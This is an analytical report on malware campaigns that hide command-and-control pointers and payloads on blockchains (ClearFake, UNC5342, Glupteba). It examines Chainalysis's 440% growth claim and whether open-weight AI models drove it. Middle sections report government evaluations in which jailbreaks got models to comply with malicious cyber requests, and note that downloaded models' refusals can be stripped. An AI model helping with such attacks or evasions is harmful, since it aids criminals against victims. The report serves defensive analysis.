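Wordfence found the malware under more than 4,000 filenames, many of them imitating the names of ordinary WordPress files, so a website owner cannot find it by searching for a particular name. The number of hacked sites could be lower than 4,000 or much higher, because one site can contain several copies under different names and the same name can appear on any number of sites.

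IntelFusions names no culprit. The theft of administrators' passwords would suit almost anyone, from a spammer to a spy.

### ClearFake, three years on

ClearFake was still active in September 2026. McEoin (2026), in *ClearFake 2026*, found it delivering malware to both Windows and Mac users.

A day earlier, Cisco's Talos had published its own investigation. Vanja Svajcer of Talos explained in the Talos Takes podcast episode *ClickFix, EtherHiding, and the rise of malicious code in the blockchain* that it began with an alert at a Ukrainian government organisation. Svajcer traced the alert to fake tests that asked visitors to prove they were human, and to malicious code on BNB Smart Chain.

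Svajcer (2026), in *ClearFake WebDAV infection chain delivers Amatera stealer, ZigCryptoStealer, and NetSupport Manager*, judged with moderate confidence that the attackers were not targeting any particular organisation. They wanted passwords and cryptocurrency, and mainly used a program called Amatera to get them. Some infections ended with ZigCryptoStealer, and others with NetSupport Manager, a commercial remote-control product that criminals often misuse. If so, someone at the government office had come across the same trap as the other victims.

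The case shows the risk of attributing an attack based on who the victim is. If Talos had stopped investigating after the first alert, a common criminal campaign might have been recorded as an attack on the Ukrainian state.

Google links ClearFake to the group UNC5142, which it last saw active in July 2025. ClearFake's activity in 2026 shows that somebody was still using the method, but it doesn't prove that UNC5142 was behind it, because criminals can sell or copy one another's software.

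### How state and criminal use compare

Government operators and criminal gangs have both put payloads and pointers on blockchains, so the stored data alone is a poor way to tell them apart.

| Campaign | Blockchains | Data on the blockchain | What the attackers took |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNC5342 | BNB Smart Chain, Ethereum, Tron, Aptos | Payloads and pointers | Passwords, wallet data, files |
| Iranian case | Bitcoin | Pointers | Unknown |
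| Rental service | Polygon | Pointers | Depends on the customer |
| UAC-0277 | Polygon or Ethereum | A pointer and a setting | Passwords, wallet data |
| KREMLIN | Ethereum | Pointers | Banking sessions |
| WordPress malware | Ethereum | Server addresses and a key | Administrators' passwords |
| ClearFake | BNB Smart Chain | Malicious code | Passwords, cryptocurrency |

The groups differ more clearly in how they choose victims. UNC5342's recruiters pick a person with access to something valuable and target them through a conversation and an interview. Most of the criminals hack websites and wait for visitors. The attackers in Ukraine filtered visitors by operating system and search engine, but apparently didn't care who they were.

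UNC5342 also put more work into its backups, spreading its directions over several blockchains, each with its own software and access providers. The criminals behind the WordPress malware stayed on Ethereum and used extra contracts and a long list of providers as backups. That takes less effort, and it may be enough for an operation that can tolerate losing some of its infected machines.

North Korea's operators are hard to distinguish from ordinary criminals because they also steal cryptocurrency, though they do it for the state. Their malware takes much the same things as ClearFake's, so a victim whose wallet has been emptied might not be able to tell which of the two was responsible. The backdoor and the interest in employers' networks are clearer signs of a government's involvement.

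The state groups, which now account for much of the activity that Chainalysis tracks, adopted methods that criminals had used first. Glupteba's operators were using Bitcoin in 2019, and ClearFake's operators were using a smart contract more than a year before Google saw UNC5342 use one. By then researchers had publicly described both methods, so state operators could have learned them from that research rather than from criminals. None of the reports establishes that North Korea or Iran bought help from the rental service, or that the two countries worked together.

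The published figures count hacked websites, filenames and transactions, not infected devices, so they don't show how many people these campaigns infected. The access providers' logs and the attackers' own servers might contain part of the answer.

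## How the 440% increase was counted

Chainalysis counted an average of 2.06 malicious writes a day before the rise and 11.1 a day after it. The difference of 9.04 is 4.39 times the starting figure, an increase of 439%, which rounds to 440%. Bloomberg rounded the averages to two and 11 in the story that Claims Journal published, and those figures give an increase of 450%.

An increase of 440% means 5.4 times as many writes, not 4.4 times, because the increase is added to the original amount. Over a year, 2.06 writes a day comes to about 750, and 11.1 a day comes to about 4,050. Both totals are tiny for networks that handle millions of transactions a day. Because the starting rate was so low, about nine more writes a day amounted to a 440% increase.

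### Two periods

The 440% figure appears in the summary of Chainalysis's report and measures the increase since the launch of powerful Chinese AI models that anyone can download. The report's headline instead gives a year-on-year surge of 5.2 times, which is an increase of 420%. The news site BlockchainReporter gave both figures, 420% for the past year and 440% for the period since attackers began using those models.

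The two percentages describe nearly the same change. If the recent rate is 11.1 writes a day in both comparisons, the 5.2-fold figure implies about 2.13 a day a year earlier. That differs from the 2.06 a day behind the 440% figure by roughly two writes a month. The match is useful because Chainalysis chose the starting date for the 440% figure to go with its explanation of the rise, while a year-on-year comparison involves no such choice.

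Press accounts often did not distinguish between the periods. Bloomberg reported that the 440% rise took "less than a year", as did 채, but both date its start to the middle of 2025, about 14 months before Chainalysis published its report on 17 September 2026. Neither account gives an end date, but the data most likely stop some time before the report came out. 채's figures for state groups run to the second quarter of 2026, and a count from July 2025 to some point in that quarter would cover less than a year.

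The accounts also don't give the length of the earlier period. The average of 2.06 writes a day could cover six months or several years, and a long period would include times when hardly anyone used the method, making the later jump look sharper. The year-on-year figure partly eases this concern because it implies a similar rate for 2025. Averages also don't show how the rise happened. Attackers may have made about 11 writes a day since the summer of 2025, or far fewer for months and then many more in one burst.

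### Writes, attacks and victims

Chainalysis counted transactions, but its headline calls the increase a surge in "Blockchain-Assisted Cyberattacks". A news article by Uko (2026), *Blockchain-assisted cyberattacks surge fivefold, driven by Iranian and North Korean state actors*, also reports that dead-drop attacks rose 440%. One version of the headline on Udinmwen (2026), *AI is helping hackers hide malware instructions on blockchains*, applies the 440% to attacks too, and attributes the rise to AI models. Claims Journal's headline refers to a "surge in hackers", which a reader could easily take as a count of people.

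A write can be a new payload, a new server address, a correction or a test. ClearFake's and Smargaft's operators both began with test entries, which could not have infected anyone. It is unclear from accounts of the Chainalysis report whether its count excludes such tests.

A single write can also serve thousands of hacked web pages, as UNC5142's did. An attacker who rarely changes anything therefore adds little to the count, however many people the malware reaches.

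More writes may even mean that defenders are doing better, because takedowns force attackers to post new pointers. If hosting companies and security firms had doubled the speed of their takedowns, the same attackers with the same victims might have had to write twice as often. None of the published figures separates these updates from new campaigns.

Chainalysis could not have counted victims from the ledger. Claims Journal reports that the company told Bloomberg it had not tracked how many attacks succeeded or how much money victims lost. The 440% increase therefore does not measure growth in the number of people hacked or the amount stolen.

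Attackers can produce far more malicious code than ever reaches a victim. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, reports that Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples linked to AI and found that only 12 (3%) had reached devices in real use. That percentage doesn't apply to blockchain writes, but a fivefold rise in either count would be a poor measure of harm.

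Firms that count incidents report different growth rates. The South Korean security company S2W found that state-sponsored attacks by North Korea, China and Russia rose 7.5% in the first half of 2026, from 147 in the preceding six months, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *sponsored cyberattacks from N. Korea, China, Russia rise 7.5%* (2026). North Korea accounted for 99 of the incidents, up 13.8%. TRM Labs, a competitor of Chainalysis, counted 207 crypto-industry hacks in the same half-year, up roughly 150%, according to Bloomberg.

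These numbers are consistent with the 440% increase, because a state's hackers could run about as many operations as before while using blockchains in more of them or updating their dead drops more often. But the 440% doesn't measure the growth of state hacking in general, and it is more than 50 times the growth S2W counted there.

### One wallet, 2,655 transactions

A single operator can greatly change a count of writes. In *Ethereum стал тайником для управляющих серверов хакеров КНДР*, an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) describes the Ethereum route that the North Korean job-offer campaign added in 2026. Researchers found that one wallet sent 2,655 transactions between 23 June and 21 September, an average of one about every 49 minutes. That is about 29 a day, compared with 11.1 a day for everything in Chainalysis's count.

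The published accounts do not explain the difference. The dates may account for much of it. If Chainalysis's data stopped at the end of June, they could include only the wallet's first eight days, or about 230 transactions. Spread over a year, those would add only 0.6 a day. Chainalysis may also not have known about the wallet, or may have had a rule for repeated entries. Antipov reports that the attackers changed the directions to their server only four times in the 90 days, so a firm that counted changes instead of transactions would get four rather than 2,655.

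A single operator can change the percentage greatly. The rise from 2.06 to 11.1 is 9.04 writes a day, less than a third of this wallet's output, so one operator working at a third of the wallet's pace could have produced the entire 440% increase while every other attacker carried on as before. Adding the wallet's full output to the 11.1 would give about 40 writes a day, an increase of roughly 1,860%.

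There is no evidence that a single operator produced the 440% increase. Chainalysis was tracking more than 15 campaigns. Split evenly among 15 of them, 11.1 writes a day is about five a week each, a believable pace for attackers who keep losing servers. But activity varies between campaigns, and the accounts of the report give no breakdown by campaign. The number of campaigns active each month would be a steadier measure, because an attacker who automates updates would still count as one.

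### How much of it was states

As of the second quarter of 2026, groups linked to North Korea and Iran accounted for about two-thirds of the new dead-drop activity that Chainalysis observed each quarter, according to 채. State-linked groups were behind about half of all the activity it had tracked. Their share had been negligible as recently as early 2024.

State groups' share of all tracked activity is lower because the total includes the earlier years, when criminals were almost the only users. Chainalysis writes in its summary that state groups "now represent the majority" of the activity, and Bloomberg repeats this. The claim fits the two-thirds figure for new activity but seems too strong for the total.

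If "activity" here means writes, state groups made about two-thirds of the 11.1 daily writes, or 7.4, and everyone else made 3.7. If state groups made no writes in the earlier period, the others went from 2.06 a day to 3.7, a rise of about 80%. If state groups made some of the earlier writes, the others started lower and grew faster. On this reading, state groups supplied at most about four-fifths of the increase, and criminals' use of the method grew by at least 80%.

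The states' share is as sensitive to one busy operator as the total is. If the count included none of the 2,655 transactions, adding that wallet at its full rate would raise the states' share of new writes from two-thirds to about nine-tenths, without any new group or victim.

The states' share also depends on attribution, which can change. When investigators attribute an unidentified campaign to a government, its old writes move from the non-state count to the state count. Some of the growth in the states' share since early 2024 could therefore come from analysts recognising state groups more often. Any writes that UNC5342 made before Google spotted it would be on the blockchain, but only someone who had connected the account to the group could label them as North Korean.

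### What the count leaves out

채 reports that Chainalysis was tracking dead drops on five main blockchains and in more than ten named malware families. Neither 채 nor Bloomberg lists the five blockchains. The North Korean, Iranian and Russian-speaking operations that 채 describes use Tron, Aptos, BNB Smart Chain, Bitcoin and Polygon between them. Several other campaigns use Ethereum, and Raghuprasad reports that attackers also use Solana, for a total of seven.

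So at least two of those seven are outside the main five, though Chainalysis may still watch them less closely. Any writes it misses make the daily average too low. Their effect on the percentage is harder to judge. If attackers moved from a blockchain that Chainalysis doesn't follow to one that it does, the count would rise even if their activity hadn't changed, and a move the other way would hide real growth.

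Better detection could also have contributed to the increase. Thomson Reuters interprets growth in reported crypto crime partly as a sign that the industry has become better at identifying it. Public interest in blockchain dead drops grew after Google's October 2025 reports, in the middle of the period Chainalysis was measuring. If more people were looking for dead drops after that, they would have found more of them.

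The ledger's permanence limits this problem. An analyst who identifies an attacker's account today can count everything it has ever written, so the old writes of a campaign discovered in 2026 can be added to the earlier totals. With most other kinds of malware, evidence from two years ago may have disappeared with the attackers' servers. But the analyst has to find the account first, usually from a copy of the malware, and copies are easier to get while a campaign is running. Small campaigns that ended before anyone was looking may never be counted, which would make the earlier average too low and the increase too large.

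Late discovery can also make recent figures too low. Chainalysis has made large revisions for this reason in a different dataset, its estimates of illicit money. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the estimate for 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion, an increase of 90% within a year, as the firm identified more of the addresses involved. Its annual estimates since 2020 had grown by an average of 25% from one report to the next. If dead drops follow the same pattern, the 11.1 figure will rise as investigators find campaigns that are running now.

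Missing old campaigns make the percentage too high, and undiscovered new ones make it too low. Nobody has published enough to show which effect is larger. A real increase still seems more likely than better detection alone, because detection could explain the whole rise only if the count had missed four of every five earlier writes in a record that anyone can still search.

Chainalysis has a commercial interest in reporting a large increase, because it sells blockchain investigation software and threat alerts, and advertises to cybersecurity teams among other customers. In the report it warns that traditional threat-intelligence products can miss activity on blockchains, leaving "a visibility gap that blockchain intelligence can help close". This interest doesn't make the count wrong, and the firm was open with Bloomberg about what it had not measured. But Thomson Reuters notes that the companies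 producing such reports also hold some of the largest datasets on the subject, so few outsiders can check them. Outsiders could check the 440% figure if they had a list of the accounts and contracts Chainalysis included, because every write behind it is still on a public ledger.

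## Whether open AI models caused the increase

Chainalysis says the increase began when a new generation of AI models was released. Its summary describes them as highly capable Chinese models with "no restrictions on generating malicious code". They are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run privately and modify, although Chainalysis and much of the press call them open-source. Bloomberg's story in Claims Journal puts their release in mid-2025 and doesn't name any of them.

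Read literally, the summary states only that attackers used dead drops more after the models came out. According to Claims Journal, Chainalysis makes a stronger claim, that the models are letting hackers attack on a larger scale while growing state involvement makes the attacks more sophisticated.

### How the models might help attackers

A model could write malware for an attacker who can't program, or help one who can to work faster. Closed models, such as OpenAI's and Google's, can write code too, but they run on the companies' own servers, so the companies can cut off users they catch abusing them, which isn't possible when someone runs a downloaded model on a private machine. "This gives malicious developers greater control over the model and more privacy," Vitaly Kamluk, founder of the cybersecurity consultancy TitanHex, told Bloomberg.

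Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and companies that host closed models often add separate software on their own servers to screen what users ask. A downloaded model comes only with its trained refusals, which a skilled user can remove, and its developer cannot recall the copies. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted by the news site The Decoder, warns that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

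Some attackers do seem to want the privacy. The threat intelligence company Flashpoint has seen individual attackers increasingly run automated tools on their own machines, which makes them less dependent on AI services from the criminal underground. But in March 2026, when the increase was well under way, Check Point Research (2026) judged that attackers' use of self-hosted open models was growing but still limited in practice. Chainalysis's explanation could still be right, because a few busy operators could have produced the whole increase.

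### An association in time

Eric Jardine of Chainalysis told the crypto news site Cointelegraph that there was a "clear point-in-time association" between the models' release and the increase, but said Chainalysis had no proof that these attackers had used the models.

After this concession, the remaining evidence is a comparison of the averages before and after the release. That comparison is equally consistent with any other change around the middle of 2025. For example, closed AI models were improving over the same period, and North Korean operators had recently started using the method.

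The ledger records what someone posted, when and from which account, but not whether they used AI to write it. The malware may not reveal much about that either. Analysts first thought a coordinated team had made a malware framework called VoidLink because it was so well built. According to Check Point Research, a single developer had made it in a short time with a commercial AI programming tool. The researchers learned this from a lapse in the developer's security, not from the code. So a model may have written the malware behind a dead drop even if analysts find no trace of AI in it.

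Kamluk's point about privacy makes the claim plausible but even harder to prove. If attackers chose open-weight models because no company could watch them, no company has logs of what they asked.

### Whether the dates fit

Attackers were using blockchains long before the mid-2025 models that Chainalysis has in mind. ClearFake's operators were using a smart contract in 2023, and the North Korean group UNC5342 had adopted the practice by February 2025. The models could therefore have caused only the later growth. UNC5342 may have used them afterwards to do more, but its early start shows that a state group could adopt dead drops without them.

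The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable open-weight model, in January 2025. If attackers had only been waiting for a model like that, the number of writes should have begun to climb in the first half of the year, but those months fall in Chainalysis's quieter period. Attackers may have needed several months to learn to use R1, or they may have waited for a better model, such as the updated version, R1-0528, which came out in May. But if a model's effect could have appeared either at once or after half a year, the date of the increase is weak evidence for any particular model.

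Open-weight models also improved unevenly while the count was rising. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI rated it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1, particularly in cyber tasks. Much stronger open-weight models came out in June and July 2026, but Chainalysis was already measuring the rise by then, so they came too late to explain it.

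### How readily the models comply

Official tests support part of Chainalysis's description of the models. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. Some of the tests used a common type of jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals. In those tests, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the US models in the comparison answered 8%.

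This is the most relevant test because R1-0528 was available just as the increase began. It shows that the model had restrictions but they were easy to get around, which for an attacker may be almost the same as having none.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI gave it 30 requests with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as developing payloads or evading defences. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, so it is wrong to say that this model has "no restrictions".

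However, GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it 10 practical tasks. These required it to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, over as many as 300 turns. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with cyber offence when the request isn't openly malicious. CAISI also treats its results as a lower bound on misuse because it left the model's refusals intact, and an attacker could remove them.

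*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports much the same about Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot AI model. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. But it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. It did complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in one of 10 attempts. The testers estimated that this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

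These are much harder jobs than posting a server's address on a blockchain, so an open-weight model could be well behind the best closed ones and still help with a dead drop. But because the posting is easy, the argument that attackers needed the models is weaker, and criminals were already doing it in 2023. A model might save attackers more effort on the malware that uses the dead drop, or on the fake pages and messages that trick people into installing it.

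### Malware with an AI connection

Of the 405 samples in Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), 12 reached real devices. The study's design limits what it can show about the increase, so this finding is weaker evidence against Chainalysis than it may seem.

Unit 42 gathered the samples from its own analysis system, the malware-sharing site VirusTotal and published research. It included any sample in which AI was part of the malware, its delivery or its branding. These ranged from programs that called a language model while running to cryptocurrency miners whose only link to AI was "ChatGPT" in the filename. Most of the 393 samples that never reached a customer's device were demonstrations by researchers, tests of security products or ordinary malware that used an AI company's name as bait.

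Unit 42 then searched for the samples in records from customers' devices. Those records run from December 2024 to June 2025, ending at about the time Chainalysis's increase begins, so the study can't show whether AI-written malware became more common in the second half of 2025. The 3% figure may also be too low for the samples as a whole if some were written after June 2025, since those could not have appeared in the records.

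Seven of the 12 samples were versions of one ransomware program, FunkSec. Several research teams believe its developer wrote it partly with AI. The developer produced all seven versions in the first six days of January 2025, and Unit 42 takes that pace as a sign of AI assistance. If that is right, FunkSec supports the general idea that AI speeds up malware development. It would also mean that an attacker was using AI this way about half a year before the date Chainalysis emphasises, and before DeepSeek released R1 later in January 2025.

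The 12 are programs, not victims, and one of them, a fake recipe app, appeared at more than 50 organisations. Unit 42 found that AI had changed how attackers wrote the code but not how the code behaved. It also found that products sold by its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer. The study has no data on people who don't use those products.

The security company Arctic Wolf has evidence more favourable to Chainalysis. A substantial share of the AI-assisted malware it reviewed had a filename beginning with DeepSeek's name, and the company describes R1 as a prevalent tool in the dataset. This connects a Chinese open-weight model with people making malware, but a filename is weak evidence of that connection, as Unit 42's fake ChatGPT programs show. DeepSeek also offers its models through a hosted service, so the name wouldn't establish that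 anyone had run R1 privately.

Arctic Wolf could link only 1.4% of the AI-assisted malware to targeted attacks or known attackers. Groups linked to North Korea and Iran make up most of the new activity in Chainalysis's count, so the Arctic Wolf samples may come largely from different people.

### Attackers also use closed models

AI could have contributed to the increase even if open-weight models did not. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The account holders were using Claude, Anthropic's closed model. The company compared their activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques.

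The study covers the months before the increase and much of the increase, so it matches Chainalysis's period better than Unit 42's. But Anthropic chose the 832 accounts from a larger number of banned accounts because it had enough detail about them to identify their techniques. The sample can show how some attackers used Claude, but not what share of attackers use AI or whether that share rose after the middle of 2025. No one could do the same study of a downloaded model, because there are no accounts to review.

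Bans didn't keep all attackers away from closed models. Lawfare, a US site on law and national security, cites a report by OALABS Research on one hacker who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. VoidLink's developer also used a commercial product. In 2025, an attacker who wanted the strongest available help had reason to choose a closed model despite the risk of losing the account.

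Lawfare assessed that open-weight models speed up the work of expert users but can't conduct a whole campaign unaided. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) similarly concludes that AI mostly added to attackers' existing methods and did not replace them. These findings fit poorly with the idea that the models enabled many beginners to become attackers. If experts gain most, the main beneficiaries would be established groups such as UNC5342.

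### Other explanations

The strongest rival explanation is that state groups adopted the technique. As Claims Journal summarizes its view, Chainalysis attributes the larger scale of attacks to AI and their sophistication to governments. But state groups were responsible for about two-thirds of the new activity, so much of the scale comes from them too. The evidence for their role is also stronger, because Chainalysis has attributed particular campaigns to state groups and nobody has publicly traced any blockchain write to an open-weight model.

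That still leaves open why state groups posted so much more. They may have used AI, or they may have seen that the method worked and assigned more people to it. Both explanations could be true, in which case the models would have helped state groups expand rather than being a separate cause.

The rental service on Polygon helps criminals without technical skill in much the same way as a model does. If the service gained customers after the middle of 2025, writes from small, inexperienced attackers would have increased, as the AI explanation also predicts. However, the operator may have used a model to build the service.

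More frequent updates are even easier to explain without AI. The North Korean wallet with 2,655 transactions was almost certainly running on a timer, which programmers have known how to write for decades.

Closer observation, possibly aided by AI, probably accounts for some of the rise too. Chainalysis advertises AI agents for analysing blockchains, and if its researchers used such tools to search for dead drops, they would have found more. There is no evidence that this affected the 440% figure.

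On present evidence, state adoption explains more of the increase than open-weight models do. AI probably helped, since programmers now use it widely, but how much is unknown, and any specific role for Chinese open-weight models is a guess.

### What evidence would settle it

The most direct evidence would come from the attackers' own machines. Police might seize a computer with a downloaded model and a record of its use, or an operator might expose such files by accident, as VoidLink's developer did. One such case would prove only that one group had used a model. To show that models caused the increase, investigators would need similar evidence for the groups that made most of the writes, and some reason to think those groups would have made fewer without a model.

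Chainalysis could test its explanation with data it already has. If the models made the method accessible to less skilled people, a monthly count by campaign should show many new, small operators after the middle of 2025. If state adoption or automatic updates caused the increase, the count should show a few accounts posting much more often. Separating the rental service's contracts would show how many of the apparent newcomers were its customers.

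A comparison with malware that doesn't use blockchains would also help. Hiding a server's address in a social media post, for example, takes broadly similar skills, so that practice should have grown over the same months if AI had made malware easier to write in general. If only the blockchain version grew fivefold, the cause is more likely to be something particular to blockchains, such as their resistance to takedowns.

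## Why the stored data is hard to remove

Chainalysis describes dead drops as "nearly impossible to seize or take down", and Guardio wrote in 2023 that there was "NO WAY TO STOP" the ClearFake contract. But Kojusner and colleagues call such operations "not unstoppable". The disagreement is partly about what counts as stopping them. Defenders might want to delete data that is already on a blockchain, keep new data off it, or prevent infected devices from reading it. Nobody has a practical way to delete the data, but companies can block reads, and some have.

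### Deleting old data

A large public blockchain such as Bitcoin has thousands of nodes, and each node's operator controls only one copy of the ledger. An operator can take that copy offline or delete it, and some discard old blocks to save space, but the other copies survive. If an operator edited an old entry, the other nodes would reject the altered version.

A court could order an operator within its reach to erase a copy, but the rest of the network would keep theirs. Google's *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2021), filed against the alleged operators of Glupteba, states that "no administrator has control" of the information recorded in a blockchain.

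The users of a blockchain can agree to change its rules. Most of Ethereum's users did so in 2016 to reverse a large theft, adopting new software that moved the stolen funds. But the record of the theft stayed in the ledger, and the users who objected kept the old version running as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. Users are unlikely to organise a similar change over a malware update that cost its author $1.37.

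Deletion would also be less useful than it seems. Old pointers help investigators more than attackers, and malware that reads a smart contract retrieves only the current data. Deletion would help most where attackers have stored a complete payload, since that code doesn't depend on a server to deliver it.

### The controller's keys

Only the person who controls a malicious contract can easily change what it returns. Magee and colleagues explain that UNC5142 did this by using its controlling wallet to call functions it had written into its contracts.

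Police could call the same functions only if they had the keys to such a wallet, which they might find when arresting an operator. They could then blank out the pointer or redirect the infected devices to their own server. Nozomi Networks, a security company that traced Glupteba's Bitcoin transactions, likewise says that nobody can take over that botnet through the blockchain without the private key to the operators' account.

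In a September 2022 call, a lawyer for the two named defendants, both in Russia, offered Google the keys to Bitcoin addresses associated with the Glupteba botnet, according to the judge's account quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2022). In return, the defendants wanted $1 million each, $110,000 in legal fees and Google's agreement not to report them to law enforcement. Google rejected the offer as extortionate and reported it.

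The defendants said the keys would help Google shut the botnet down. They also said they no longer had the keys, but that Valtron, the Russian firm they had worked for, would supply them. Even if Google had bought the real keys, it might not have been able to shut the botnet down, because the seller could have kept a copy, and anyone with a copy could have posted another server address after Google posted its own.

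### Refusing new data

Validators, called miners on Bitcoin, are the computers that choose which new transactions to add to a blockchain. A validator can leave out an attacker's transaction, but unless nearly all the others do the same, the transaction is only delayed a little. After the US government imposed sanctions on the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash in 2022, many of the companies that assemble Ethereum's blocks excluded its transactions. Others kept including them, and the service continued to work.

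Validators would also need to recognise the attackers' transactions. A short piece of encrypted data looks much like any other, and attackers can open a new account in seconds. They would find it harder to abandon a contract whose address is already in thousands of hacked web pages. If validators refused every update to that contract, it would keep pointing to the last server the attackers had chosen, which a hosting company could shut down. None of the reports on these campaigns describes validators doing this.

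This would be easier to try on BNB Smart Chain than on Bitcoin or Ethereum, because BNB Smart Chain has only a few dozen active validators. They showed that they can act together in October 2022, when they halted the network for several hours after a large theft. But a halt also stops all legitimate payments, so it isn't a practical response to a contract that someone updates once a month.

In 2023, BNB Smart Chain told Krebs on Security that it had blacklisted ClearFake's addresses and that its technicians were trying to link them to "know your customer" records, which cryptocurrency exchanges collect when they check customers' identities. A match could identify an attacker who had bought coins through an exchange under a real name.

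The statement did not explain what the blacklist prevented. It may have meant warning labels, refusals by BNB Smart Chain's own public servers, or refusals by validators. A list of known addresses doesn't cover contracts that attackers create later, and the blacklist didn't keep the method off the network. UNC5142 was still updating contracts there in July 2025. Magee and colleagues found that its scripts typically read them through a public node at a Binance web address. ClearFake's scripts had also used Binance's servers in 2023.

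### Blocking reads

Google disputes the claim that dead drops are unstoppable, mainly because the malware it studied depended on access providers. A provider can refuse requests for a malicious contract's data and suspend the account that sends them.

Google asked this of the companies that UNC5342 was using. Kojusner and colleagues report that "responsible" providers acted quickly, while several other platforms "remained unresponsive". They call this indifference a significant concern because it could help the technique spread. They don't say how many companies were in each group or name the ones that failed to respond.

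The North Korean group's malware queried several services at the same time, which Google's researchers think was probably a precaution in case one failed. If nine out of ten providers block such malware, it can still get its data from the tenth. Blocking reads therefore works best against attackers who rely on only one or two services. The WordPress malware that Wordfence found lists 21 providers, so blocking its reads would take a lot of cooperation.

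#### Block explorers

A block explorer is a website where people look up transactions and contracts. Its operators can label an address as malicious, as BscScan did in the ClearFake case, but the label doesn't stop malware from reading the data stored at that address.

Some explorers have a more useful power because they also act as access providers. They answer automated requests from other people's software, and they can refuse those requests. UNC5342's malware got its Ethereum data from several explorers through such requests. A company could mark a contract as malicious on its website while its automated service kept supplying the contract's data, unless it connected the two.

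Guardio asked in 2023 why Binance didn't refuse all queries to addresses already tagged as malicious. This seems a reasonable request, since someone had already identified the addresses. The block would apply only to servers that Binance ran, so attackers could switch to another provider, but they would have had to edit the script on more than 500 hacked websites. Someone would also need a way to correct false tags.

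Guardio also suggested disabling the read function for unvalidated contracts, which would cause much more trouble. Wallets and other ordinary software constantly use this function to look up balances and prices, although Guardio describes it as a debugging tool. New and obscure contracts would stop working until someone approved them, and whoever approved them would become the kind of central authority that public blockchains are designed to avoid.

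#### Blocking all blockchain traffic

Instead of finding malicious contracts, a network operator could block all requests to blockchain services. Chainalysis reportedly considers this unrealistic because it would also stop wallets, exchanges and decentralised finance (DeFi) from working. DeFi includes lending, trading and similar services that run on smart contracts.

These services read blockchains constantly, often through the same access providers as the malware. A wallet app has to look up a user's balance to display it. An exchange has to confirm that a customer's deposit is on the ledger before crediting the account. A DeFi borrower needs to track the value of their collateral, because the loan contract may sell it if its price falls too far. A borrower who lost access to the blockchain while the price was falling could lose money even if no attacker was involved.

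Nozomi Networks advises organisations to block blockchain-related domains on their own networks. A dental practice or a school could probably do this with little disruption, but a cryptocurrency exchange couldn't, and neither could an internet provider whose customers use cryptocurrency wallets. UNC5342's preferred targets are cryptocurrency companies, which are also the least able to block this traffic.

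#### Several blockchains at once

When attackers use several blockchains, more companies have to cooperate. UNC5342's sequence of directions runs through Tron, Aptos and BNB Smart Chain, and the operator of a Tron server has no control over Aptos.

The companies also need to act at the same time. If defenders block the Tron directions on Monday and plan to deal with Aptos on Thursday, infected devices will use Aptos in the meantime. The attackers will also have three days' warning, and they can redirect the devices with one transaction. Getting several companies, perhaps in different countries, to accept the evidence and agree on a time is harder than the blocking itself, since each company has only a few addresses to block.

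### ClearFake and Cloudflare

Before ClearFake's operators used a blockchain, they kept part of their code on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs small programs on Cloudflare's machines. Scripts on the hacked websites fetched the code from there. Cloudflare blocked the accounts, so the scripts could no longer fetch the code. Guardio thought this could have halted the entire campaign.

The operators then moved that one component from Cloudflare to BNB Smart Chain and left the rest of the operation as it was. Guardio's researchers found that the code in the contract was identical to what Cloudflare's service had been returning, except for the domain it led to. They saw the same domains and IP addresses in use, and the next stage of the attack still came from the same Russian-based IP address.

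Cloudflare could remove the code from its own service, but BNB Smart Chain had no equivalent way to delete it. After the move, a hosting company could still have disconnected the server in Russia, or the Russian authorities could have seized it. Nothing in Guardio's account suggests that anyone had forced the operators to change that server, though they often changed domains. Whether the server stayed up depended more on the cooperation available in Russia than on the blockchain.

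Takedowns had some effect in this case, although it is sometimes cited as an example of their futility. Cloudflare forced the operators to find a new method and change the script on their hacked websites. After that, the operators only had to update the contract when a domain was blocked.

### Glupteba and Google

In December 2021, Google acted against Glupteba through hosting companies, domain names and a court at the same time. Over the previous year, it had removed about 63 million Google Docs that distributed the malware, along with 1,183 Google accounts, 908 cloud projects and 870 advertising accounts. Cloudflare and other companies then helped take down servers and put warning pages in front of the malicious domains.

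Google filed its lawsuit on 7 December against the two men in Russia and 15 unnamed people. Judge Denise Cote in New York granted a temporary restraining order, according to SDNY Blog's *Judge Cote Grants Google a TRO Against Operators of Malicious Botnet*. Google's *New action to combat cyber crime* says the botnet had about a million infected Windows devices and that its operators should have lost control of it "for now". Google expected them to try to regain control through the Bitcoin blockchain.

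Nozomi Networks later searched the whole Bitcoin blockchain for Glupteba's hidden server names and matched the results with domain registrations. It found that the operators had registered three new domains on 6 December. They posted the first to the blockchain on 7 December, the day Google sued, and the other two over the next two days. Nozomi's timeline has seven updates between then and 29 December. Two of those updates led to servers on Tor, which Glupteba had not used for its command servers before. Tor has no registrar that can suspend an address.

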